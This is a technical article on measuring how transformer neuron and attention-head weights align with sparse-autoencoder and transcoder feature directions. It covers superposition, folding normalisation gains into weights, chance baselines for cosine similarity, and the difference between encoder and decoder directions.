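# Measuring how neuron and attention-head weights align with sparse feature directions in transformers

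## Units, weight vectors and sparse codes

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal parts, whereas behavioural testing looks only at inputs and outputs. Most of the work concerns transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. Researchers can describe the inside of a transformer by listing its components, chiefly neurons and attention heads, whose weights stay fixed after training. They can also list features, which are properties of the text that the network seems to represent, such as "legal citation" or "past tense". To connect the two lists, they often compute the cosine of the angle between a neuron's weight vector and the direction that stands for a feature. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. How to interpret the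 cosine depends on what the two vectors do inside the network.

### The residual stream and its units

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of $d$ numbers. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. In a standard layer the attention heads come first and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of neurons) follows:

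$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x,\ \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The dimension $d$ runs from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The stream has no privileged basis, meaning that its individual coordinates have no special status. If we rotate the stream and make the matching rotation in every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model behaves exactly as before. Such a rotation changes the coordinates of vectors but preserves the angles between them, which is a good reason to compare vectors by their angle.

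An MLP neuron touches the stream through two vectors of length $d$. It takes the dot product of its input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ with the stream, adds a bias $b$, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get its activation:

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x + b)$$

It then adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. This is all that "reading" and "writing" mean here: a dot product on the way in, a scaled vector on the way out. A common choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output of the whole MLP is the sum of $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ over its neurons, plus a constant. (Many recent models use gated neurons, which have a second input vector.)

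An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token $j$ it computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$. It then averages these vectors with weights $A_{ij}$, which set how much token $i$ attends to token $j$, and adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the residual stream at token $i$. Two more matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine the weights $A_{ij}$. A head therefore reads and writes through matrices, often 64 or 128 dimensions wide, while a neuron uses one vector to read and one to write. "Unit" means either a neuron or a head.

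An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and the later layers contain just as many neurons. The neurons therefore can't each have their own dimension.

### Features as directions, and superposition

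Why think of a feature as a direction at all? The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction of their own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

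$$x = \sum_j c_j f_j$$

Only $d$ directions can be mutually orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, but a high-dimensional space has room for many more that are almost orthogonal. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these almost orthogonal directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. The drawback is that when two directions overlap, the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of the other, which is called interference.

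Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data to test whether superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, arises in training. Each input feature was zero with probability $S$ and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU, with a loss that weighted more important features more heavily. With 20 features, five dimensions and every feature always present, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs with exactly opposite directions. This shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

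Suppose five feature directions are spread evenly around a circle, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31. A ReLU neuron with no bias, whose input weights point exactly along feature 1, gives 1 when feature 1 is present alone and 0.31 when either neighbour is present alone. A bias of −0.31 removes those false responses, but if both neighbours appear together without feature 1, their contributions add up to 0.62 and the neuron still fires. Such coincidences are rare when features are rare, which is why superposition suits rare features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions.

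### Why neurons respond to unrelated things

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites earlier work on vision models, from 2013, in which individual neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

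Superposition offers an explanation, because a layer that needs more features than it has neurons must use at least some neurons for several features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Sparse Transformer*. They first trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP and only eight allowed to be active at a time, which made its neurons much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model. They then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. About 20 neurons in the copy carried 80% of the activity associated with each original neuron, and each neuron in the copy drew 80% of its activity from about 150 original neurons. The four largest contributors to one neuron in the copy concerned body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

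A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each one predicts a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss even without superposition. So a neuron may respond to two features because their directions interfere or because responding to both is useful, and the list of inputs that activate it looks much the same in both cases.

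### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If activations are sums of a few features drawn from a large stock, one can try to learn the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this for one place in the model. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes a long vector $z$ of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b'$$

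Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert z\rVert_1$. The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the sum of absolute activations penalises using many features, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the second term. A newer variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest entries of $z$. Row $j$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of feature $j$, the vector onto which the SAE projects $x$ to determine whether the feature is active. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, the vector that an active feature adds to the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) forced the two to be identical because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be about the same as the one that defines it. Bricken and colleagues let them differ,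 as does most later work.

Which weight vectors an SAE's feature directions can be compared with directly depends on the activations the SAE was trained on. Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual stream, so their feature directions have length $d$ and their cosine with $w_{\text{in}}$ or $w_{\text{out}}$ can be computed directly. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 MLP neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features. Each of their feature directions has one entry per neuron, so its cosine with a residual-stream vector is undefined until one space is mapped into the other.

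A transcoder has the same two equations but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so the loss becomes $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method because SAE features tend to be dense combinations of many neurons, which makes it impractical to trace a feature through an MLP neuron by neuron. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP with a wider one in which few hidden units are active at once. Its encoder and decoder directions apply at the same points in the model as the neurons' input and output weights, respectively, so transcoder features are the learned features most similar to neurons and the most natural to compare with them.

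Both objectives reward a sparse and accurate description, but more than one description may qualify, so neither objective guarantees that the learned features are the ones the model uses. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Where the practice came from

Comparing weights with features has two older roots, one of which is vision science. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field described natural images as sums of a few elements from a learned dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), traces SAEs directly to that work. Use of this approach on language models grew rapidly in 2023, with the papers by Cunningham, Bricken and their colleagues.

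The other source of this work is the idea that a neuron's weights can be interpreted directly. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called the input weights a key, which matches some pattern in the text, and the output weights a value, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the match. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. This view is historically important because it described each neuron as one vector that detects a pattern and another that contributes to the output, the same format that SAE and transcoder features would later have. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as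 Sparse Autoencoders*, later revived the key-value view as a baseline for learned features.

### Tuning, and what alignment measures

Alignment is the cosine between a unit's weight vector and a feature's encoder or decoder direction. It measures how closely the two point in the same direction and can be computed from the weights without running the model.

Tuning, by contrast, is how a unit's activation depends on which features are present in real inputs. Measuring it requires running text through the model and recording, for instance, the unit's average activation when a feature is present and when it is absent. The result depends on the choice of text and the range of activations examined. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged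 by their strongest activations alone, but noticeably less interpretable when activations were sampled from the whole range. Geva and colleagues would have missed this difference because they looked only at the top 25 fragments.

Then there is the matter of which features a unit's output affects. The answer can be quite unlike the unit's tuning. Cunningham and colleagues describe an SAE feature that is active on apostrophes, and when they removed it from the stream, the prediction that fell most was the letter "s". That pair at least makes sense together. In Geva and colleagues' model the link was often hard to see at all. They checked how often the token that a neuron's output weights most favoured was also the next token in the fragment that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened, and in the upper layers the rate reached 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected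 by chance but still low. (The lower layers may simply not write in the vocabulary's terms, as Geva and colleagues point out.)

High alignment between a neuron's weights and the "legal citation" direction does not by itself show that the neuron detects or promotes legal citations, though people often read it that way. Substituting the sum of features into the neuron's formula shows how much this reading leaves out.

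$$a = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j c_j\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot f_j)\Big)$$

Alignment with feature $j$ measures one dot product in this sum, with its scale removed. The formula also includes every other feature present at the same time, the strengths $c_j$, the bias and the nonlinearity. The effect of the output $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ depends on how often the neuron is active and which later units read from that direction. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider weights that reflect interference a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to a general account of a model.

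Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2021 that some MLP neurons have input and output weights with a cosine near -1, meaning they point in nearly opposite directions. Such a neuron subtracts from the residual stream roughly what it reads there. It may be clearing out information that later layers no longer need, or it may delete that information only in certain contexts. The cosine is the same in both cases.

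## Computing the cosine and judging whether it is large

The cosine between a weight vector $w$ and a feature direction $f$ is their dot product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos(w,f)=\frac{w\cdot f}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert f\rVert}$$

Computing the cosine takes one line of code. Most mistakes come from choosing what to use for $w$ and $f$, or from deciding which of a few billion cosines are worth explaining.

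### Putting weights and features in the same basis

Suppose an SAE describes the residual stream between layers 10 and 11 of a model. The neurons of layer 10 have just written to the stream at that point, and the neurons of layer 11 will read from it after that layer's attention heads have added their outputs. So it makes sense to compare the SAE's features with the output weights of layer 10's neurons and the input weights of layer 11's. One could also compute cosines with the neurons of layer 30, because all these vectors have $d$ coordinates. But Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that an equal number of coordinates doesn't show that a direction represents the same thing in two places, and that anyone who carries it across unchanged needs to justify doing so.

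Then there is normalisation. Most transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, a step known as LayerNorm. Many recent models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, write as

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\odot g$$

where $g$ is a learned vector of $d$ gains and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Dividing by $\lVert x\rVert$ changes the scale of the input by the same factor for every neuron, so it can't affect an angle between weights and features. The gains can. Since $w\cdot(g\odot x)=(g\odot w)\cdot x$, a neuron with stored weights $w$ really reads from the stream along $g\odot w$, and that is the vector to compare with a feature of the stream. Researchers call this folding in the gains. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which we can reproduce by subtracting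 from $g\odot w$ its own average.

The correction can be large. For example, in two dimensions, if the stored weights are $(1,1)$ and the gains are $(3,1)$, the folded weights are $(3,1)$. The cosine with a stream feature along the first axis is 0.71 for the stored weights and 0.95 for the folded weights.

If a transcoder reads the stream after normalisation, its encoder directions and the neuron's stored weights act on the same vector, so no folding is necessary. Folding the gains into both would still change the cosine. For example, weights $(1,1)$ and an encoder direction $(1,-1)$ have a cosine of 0, but folding in the same gains, $(3,1)$, turns them into $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, which have a cosine of 0.8. Both calculations are consistent because they describe the same neuron and feature in differently stretched coordinates. A reported cosine should therefore specify the coordinates used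 to compute it.

Gemma 3 applies a second RMSNorm to the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. With gains $g'$, a neuron's contribution to the stream points along $g'\odot w_{\text{out}}$, so that is the vector to compare with directions learned from the stream. The division by length again doesn't change the direction, but it depends on the other neurons' activations at that token, so the weights no longer determine how strongly a neuron writes. For a transcoder on such a model, one has to check whether it predicts the MLP's output before or after this second RMSNorm.

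### From a table of cosines to one score

Gemma 3 4B has a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions and 10,240 neurons in each MLP. Comparing one layer's neurons with a dictionary of 262,144 features gives about 2.7 billion cosines. The usual next step is to keep only the largest cosine for each neuron. Averaging these maxima gives the mean-max cosine similarity, which, for a set $A$ matched to a set $B$, is

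$$\text{MMCS}(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\ \max_{b\in B}\ \cos(a,b)$$

*Group-SAE* (2024) uses mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) to compare the decoder directions of two SAEs, and warns that the interpretation depends on which SAE the maximum is taken over. In general, $\text{MMCS}(A,B)$ and $\text{MMCS}(B,A)$ differ.

For example, suppose two neurons lie along the first two axes of a five-dimensional space, and five features lie along one axis each. Both neurons match a feature perfectly, so averaging each neuron's highest cosine with any feature gives 1. Averaging each feature's highest cosine with any neuron gives 0.4, because two features score 1 and three score 0. The first average is high because the dictionary covers both neurons, and the second is low because most of the dictionary's features align with neither.

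This happens in real dictionaries. For a transcoder with 256k features on Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 93% of the neurons in one layer had a feature with an absolute cosine of at least 0.7, while only about one feature in eighteen counted as a match for a neuron. Either figure alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the transcoder had mostly rediscovered neurons or had ignored them.

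Taking the maximum also allows many vectors to share the same partner. The alternative is a one-to-one assignment, usually found with the Hungarian algorithm, which picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports average similarity under both methods for pairs of SAEs trained from different random starting points. The two averages followed very similar trends. The maximum was only slightly higher, because some features' best partners were already assigned to another feature in the one-to-one matching. This suggests the choice matters little when the two dictionaries are the same size. But with 10,240 neurons and 262,144 features, a one-to-one assignment must leave at least 96% of the features without a partner, and it would also hide cases in which two features correspond to one neuron.

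### What chance alone produces

How large a cosine would we get if the weights and features had nothing to do with each other? Begin with directions drawn at random, all equally likely. We can rotate the space until $f$ lies along the first axis, and the cosine is then just the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The coordinate itself averages zero by symmetry, and its standard deviation is therefore

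$$\text{sd}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

For $d=2{,}560$ this is 0.020.

But we took a maximum over $m$ features, and the best of many tries is much larger than a typical one. When $d$ is large, the cosine follows nearly a normal distribution, and the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-dt^2/2}$. We expect about one success in $m$ tries when $m\,e^{-dt^2/2}=1$, which gives

$$t\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

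The approximation requires $d$ to be much larger than $\ln m$. For $m=262{,}144$, the logarithm is 12.5 and the formula gives 0.099. This is slightly too high because the formula omits a factor from the tail of the normal distribution, and the average best match is closer to 0.09. The largest of all 2.7 billion cosines in the table should be about 0.13. Dictionary size has little effect, since quadrupling it to a million features raises the formula's result only from 0.099 to 0.104.

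By this standard, a cosine of 0.3 is fifteen standard deviations from zero, which would be overwhelming evidence of a relationship if the vectors used all 2,560 dimensions equally. I think this assumption is the most common reason the calculation misleads. Real activations are anisotropic, meaning they vary much more in some directions than in others. Naihin and Stambler cite earlier work on "rogue" dimensions, a few coordinates with outsized values that largely determine the length of residual-stream vectors. Weights and features that both adapt to such activations may concentrate in the same part of the space without having anything more specific in common.

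Suppose that they both stay within the same 100 dimensions. The standard deviation of a chance cosine rises to 0.1, and the formula for the best of 262,144 gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 12.5}{100}}\approx 0.50$$

The approximation is rougher at this size, and a more exact calculation gives 0.44. By either estimate, a best match of 0.3 would now be lower than expected by chance.

The participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively uses, where $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the set's principal axes. It equals $d$ when the variances are all equal and 1 when a single axis has all of the variance. If $w$ and $f$ have the same pattern of variances and are otherwise independent, the standard deviation of their cosine is roughly one over the square root of this ratio.

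The participation ratio doesn't determine the best match, however. If vectors in 2,560 dimensions have, on average, a tenth of their squared length along one shared axis and the rest spread evenly over the others, the participation ratio falls to 97, and typical chance cosines are about as large as in 100 equally used dimensions. Yet the best match for a typical unit would be about 0.27 rather than 0.44, because only the shared axis can produce a large overlap. Units with more of their length along that axis would score much higher, so no single corrected value of $d$ works for both cases.

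The number of tries is also uncertain, because near-duplicate features count as one try and the number of near-duplicates depends on the type of SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) finds that standard SAEs learn mostly near-perpendicular directions. It also finds that an SAE that picks its features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over, can learn closely aligned features as long as they don't occur together.

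### Baselines that share the shape of the data

A simulation is safer than the formula. One generates fake weights that resemble the real ones in every respect except the relationship being tested, runs the same procedure on them, with the same dictionary, folding, and treatment of signs, and compares the two sets of maxima.

The easiest way to build a baseline is by shuffling. Shuffling the entries within each weight vector preserves its length and its mixture of large and small entries. But if coordinate 400, for example, is large in nearly all the weight and feature vectors, this shuffle moves the large weight entries to random positions. That removes overlap that isn't specific to any feature, so the baseline is too low. Shuffling each coordinate's values across neurons keeps coordinate 400 large, but it still breaks correlations between coordinates, so it can disrupt a dominant direction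 that is spread over many of them.

Covariance-matched random vectors retain those correlations as well. They are drawn from a normal distribution with the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the real weight vectors, so they vary most in the same directions. This baseline can be conservative. If a hundred neurons all read the same feature, their shared direction becomes part of $\Sigma$, and the random vectors will partly match that feature too. Beating the baseline is good evidence of a specific match, but a real match may not beat it.

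A different control is to train an SAE or transcoder on a model with random weights and compare its features with those weights. Dictionaries trained this way can look surprisingly meaningful, but because the model has learned nothing, any alignment must come from the architecture, the input text and the dictionary's own training. Random weights are much closer to isotropic than trained ones, so this control gives little indication of how much alignment a trained network's anisotropy would produce. I would therefore use it in addition to a covariance-matched baseline.

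Chance similarity rises slowly as dictionaries grow, because each feature has more candidates to match. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that the average similarity between SAEs trained from different random starting points fell as their dictionaries grew. Whatever caused the fall outweighed the effect of having more candidates.

### What a value means

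A cosine can be far above chance and still leave most of a neuron unexplained. If $c$ is the cosine, we can split the weight vector, scaled to length 1, into a part along the feature and a remainder $r$ of length 1 at right angles to it:

$$\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}=c\,\frac{f}{\lVert f\rVert}+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;r$$

By Pythagoras, the feature direction contains a share $c^2$ of the squared length.

| Cosine | Angle | Squared length along the feature | Squared length outside it |
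|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84° | 1% | 99% |
| 0.30 | 73° | 9% | 91% |
| 0.60 | 53° | 36% | 64% |
| 0.70 | 46° | 49% | 51% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 81% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% | 10% |

A cosine of 0.6 in 2,560 dimensions is about thirty standard deviations above the isotropic chance level, but 64% of the weight vector's squared length is still perpendicular to the feature. A second feature, perpendicular to the first, could match the same neuron even better, with a cosine of 0.8. A unit can have a cosine of at least $c$ with at most $1/c^2$ mutually perpendicular features, which allows two at 0.6 but only one above 0.71. Learned features aren't exactly perpendicular, so this limit is approximate in practice, but it gives a reason to interpret a cosine of 0.6 differently from one of 0.8.

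A threshold therefore can't come from the chance level alone. A threshold just above chance picks out units that are related to a feature. Treating a unit and a feature as the same requires a cosine high enough that little of the unit's weight vector lies outside the feature's direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 0.6 or 0.7 for transcoders because the scores fell into separate clusters there. That is a reasonable way to choose a threshold, but it depends on the clusters being visible.

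Work on synthetic data, where the true features are known, tends to use stricter thresholds. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) checks how many of 256 true features an SAE recovers, using cosine thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95. Depending on the settings, the typical best cosine for a true feature ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, and on average no more than 3.6% of the features counted as matched. In the best of those settings, roughly half of the features would have counted as matched at a threshold of 0.7. Because the count can depend so heavily on the threshold, a study that reports one should also show the whole distribution of best cosines.

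The sign of the cosine matters too. If an ordinary ReLU neuron's input weights have a cosine of −0.9 with a feature direction, that direction makes the neuron less likely to activate. If its output weights have that cosine, the neuron subtracts the direction whenever it is active. Taking the largest signed cosine misses both relationships. Taking the largest absolute cosine finds them but doesn't distinguish neurons that promote a feature from those that suppress it. It also doubles the number of candidates, but this barely changes the largest cosine expected by chance. Gated neurons can have negative activations, so they can write along their output weights or in the opposite direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features. For most purposes I would take the largest absolute cosine and report its sign.

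### Whether to use the cosine at all

The cosine leaves out the lengths of the vectors, which also affect how strongly a neuron responds to a feature. Suppose one neuron has input weights of length 0.2 and a cosine of 0.9 with a unit-length feature, and another has weights of length 3 and a cosine of 0.3. The feature changes the first neuron's input by 0.18 and the second's by 0.9, five times as much, even though the second is less aligned with it. Predicting a feature's effect on a network therefore requires the dot product, which appears in the neuron's formula.

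The scale of a weight vector is partly arbitrary. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by ten and divide its output weights by ten, the network computes the same function. The dot product between the input weights and the feature grows tenfold, but the cosine stays the same. Scale is similarly arbitrary in SAEs, so people usually fix the decoder directions at length 1 and put the scale in the encoder. The cosine therefore allows a fair comparison between units, layers and models whose scales differ arbitrarily, and we can calculate its chance level. To recover the size of the effect, we can multiply $w_{\text{in}}\cdot f$ by the length of $w_{\text{out}}$, because the arbitrary factor cancels in the product.

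Recent evidence that direction matters more than length concerns activations, not weights. Naihin and Stambler swapped either the directions or the lengths of activation vectors between random pairs of tokens in a language model. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths. They then trained SAEs that scored each feature by the cosine times $\lVert x\rVert^a$, with $a$ learned during training. The ordinary dot product corresponds to $a=1$, but $a$ settled at about 0.26. With that score, or a variant with a separate $a$ for each feature, single features were 14 to 15 percentage points more accurate at identifying labelled concepts, although the ordinary score did better on sentiment. These results support ignoring $\lVert x\rVert$, which the normalisation removes before a layer reads the stream, but nothing removes $\lVert w\rVert$ in the same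 way.

A deeper objection is that the angle itself may be arbitrary. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple recommender models, which give each user and item a vector and predict preferences from dot products. Under one common way of training these models, one can stretch any coordinate of the user vectors and shrink the same coordinate of the item vectors without changing any prediction, but the cosines between items change. One choice of stretching makes every pair of different items perpendicular. They recommend training on the cosine directly or computing similarities in the original data space.

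Bouhsine (2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*) replies that the problem comes from the training. If the item vectors must have length 1 throughout training, they can't be stretched without breaking that constraint, at least when there are enough varied items. He concedes that normalising after training doesn't help. This matters here because SAE decoder directions usually have length 1 throughout training, but a transformer's weight vectors don't.

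A transformer has the same freedom inside an attention head. Yao and colleagues show that one can apply any invertible matrix to a head's queries and a compensating one to its keys without changing what the model computes, so cosines between keys depend on which of these equivalent versions training happened to produce. The residual stream has less freedom. Once we have folded in the gains, RMSNorm divides by the length of $x$, and only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve the ratios between lengths. These leave every angle unchanged, whereas a general stretching would change what the model computes. An SAE's squared-error loss also depends on ordinary lengths. The cosine in the residual stream is therefore a well-defined property of the model, though that doesn't make it a measure of similarity in meaning.

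Yao and colleagues also distinguish vectors that are added to the stream (output weights or decoder directions) from vectors that read from it (input weights or encoder directions), which bears on which pairs to compare. If we change coordinates by a matrix $A$, an added vector $v$ becomes $Av$ and a reading vector $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. Their dot product stays the same, as it must for the network to compute the same thing, but their cosine can change. For example, if $w=(1,1)$, $v=(1,0)$ and $A$ doubles the first coordinate, the dot product remains 1 while the cosine drops from 0.71 to 0.45.

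Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to choose the geometry by meaning. They looked at the last step of a language model, where the probability of a word depends on the dot product between a vector for the context and a vector $\gamma$ for the word. That probability alone can't identify one correct inner product, for the same reason as in the recommender models. So they added a requirement: concepts that can vary independently, such as English versus French and male versus female, should be perpendicular. They called an inner product with this property a causal inner product. To calculate one, they assumed that independent concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This still left $d$ free numbers, which they fixed by convention, to get

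$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^\top\,\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma'$$

It amounts to whitening the word vectors (rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction) and then using the ordinary dot product.

Whitening may make vectors perpendicular too easily. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats a follow-up analysis that used the same whitening and finds that words for joy come out nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative cosines. Meaningless categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly") and word vectors from an untrained model gave the same result. With at least as many dimensions as words, whitening would make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular whatever they meant. This weakens later work such as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which takes near-zero values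 of the causal inner product as a sign that two concepts are separable, because one should expect near-zero values by default. The covariance also comes from the vectors for output words, so using it on neurons in the middle of a network would need a separate justification.

For two reading vectors there is another option, which takes its geometry from the activations. Let $\Sigma$ now be the covariance of the normalised stream over real text. The quantity

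$$\frac{w^\top\Sigma f}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\,\sqrt{f^\top\Sigma f}}$$

has the form of a cosine, and it equals the correlation between what the neuron reads and what the feature's encoder reads, before either applies its nonlinearity. Yao and colleagues propose a similar repair for attention keys, weighting the difference between two keys by the queries that actually occur. The price is that one has to run the model on some text, and the answer depends on which text. In return, the score is the same in any coordinates. The neuron and encoder direction that had a cosine of 0 before folding and 0.8 after it would get a single value.

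## Encoder or decoder: which feature direction to compare

The covariance-weighted score compares a neuron's input weights with a feature's encoder direction. Many comparisons use the decoder direction instead, and the two choices can rank the same neurons in opposite orders. The encoder direction is used to detect a feature, and the decoder direction is used to add it to the reconstruction. If all feature directions were perpendicular, one vector could serve as both. In superposition, feature directions overlap, so a vector that detects one feature well has to point partly away from the others.

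### Why the less aligned unit can be the more selective

Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream has two features with decoder directions $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(0.6,0.8)$. A unit with input weights $(1,0)$ has a cosine similarity of 1 with $d_1$. But when feature 2 alone is active at strength 1, the unit still receives an input of 0.6.

Another unit has input weights $(0.8,-0.6)$. Its cosine with $d_1$ is 0.8, and its response to feature 2 is $0.8\times0.6-0.6\times0.8=0$. This unit is more selective for feature 1 than the first unit, even though it is less aligned with $d_1$, so searching for a "feature 1 neuron" by decoder cosine would pick the first unit instead. A bias of −0.6 would stop the first unit from responding to feature 2, but only at strengths up to 1, and it would cut the unit's response to feature 1 from 1 to 0.4.

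If we scale the second unit's weights to $(1,-0.75)$, the unit's input equals the strength of feature 1, whatever the strength of feature 2. These weights are the ideal encoder direction $e_1$. The same reasoning gives $e_2=(0,1.25)$ for feature 2.

A unit that does not respond to feature 2 can have a cosine of at most 0.8 with $d_1$. More generally, a unit that does not respond to a set of features must have weights perpendicular to all of their directions, so its cosine with $d_1$ is at most the length of the part of $d_1$ perpendicular to those directions. Real dictionaries have many more features than the stream has dimensions, so no unit can respond to only one feature. A detector can at best avoid the interference that matters most.

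Which interference matters depends on the data. Suppose the two features vary independently, feature 2's strength has variance $v$, and the stream also contains random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The linear readout that estimates feature 1 with the smallest squared error then points along

$$d_1-0.6\,\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}\,d_2$$

The best readout is the direction $(0.8,-0.6)$ if feature 2 varies much more than the noise. If feature 2 hardly varies, perhaps because it is rare in real text, the best readout is $d_1$. When feature 2 and the noise have equal variance ($v=\sigma^2$), the best readout has a cosine of 0.96 with $d_1$ and responds to feature 2 about 37% as strongly as to feature 1.

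### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered this problem before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, in linear models that extract a signal from brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with two channels. In its simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a heartbeat and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are $(1,-1)$, which weight the second channel as heavily as the first even though it contains no signal.

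The problem is worse in their next example, where two mental states differ only in channel 1. Noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best linear classifier puts twice as much weight on channel 2. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the true state, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone, so the odd-looking weights improve the output.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the vector that describes how the signal appears in the recordings a pattern. An encoder direction is a kind of filter and a decoder direction a kind of pattern. With the filters as columns of $W$ and the patterns as columns of $A$, they prove that

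$$A=\Sigma_x\,W\,\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

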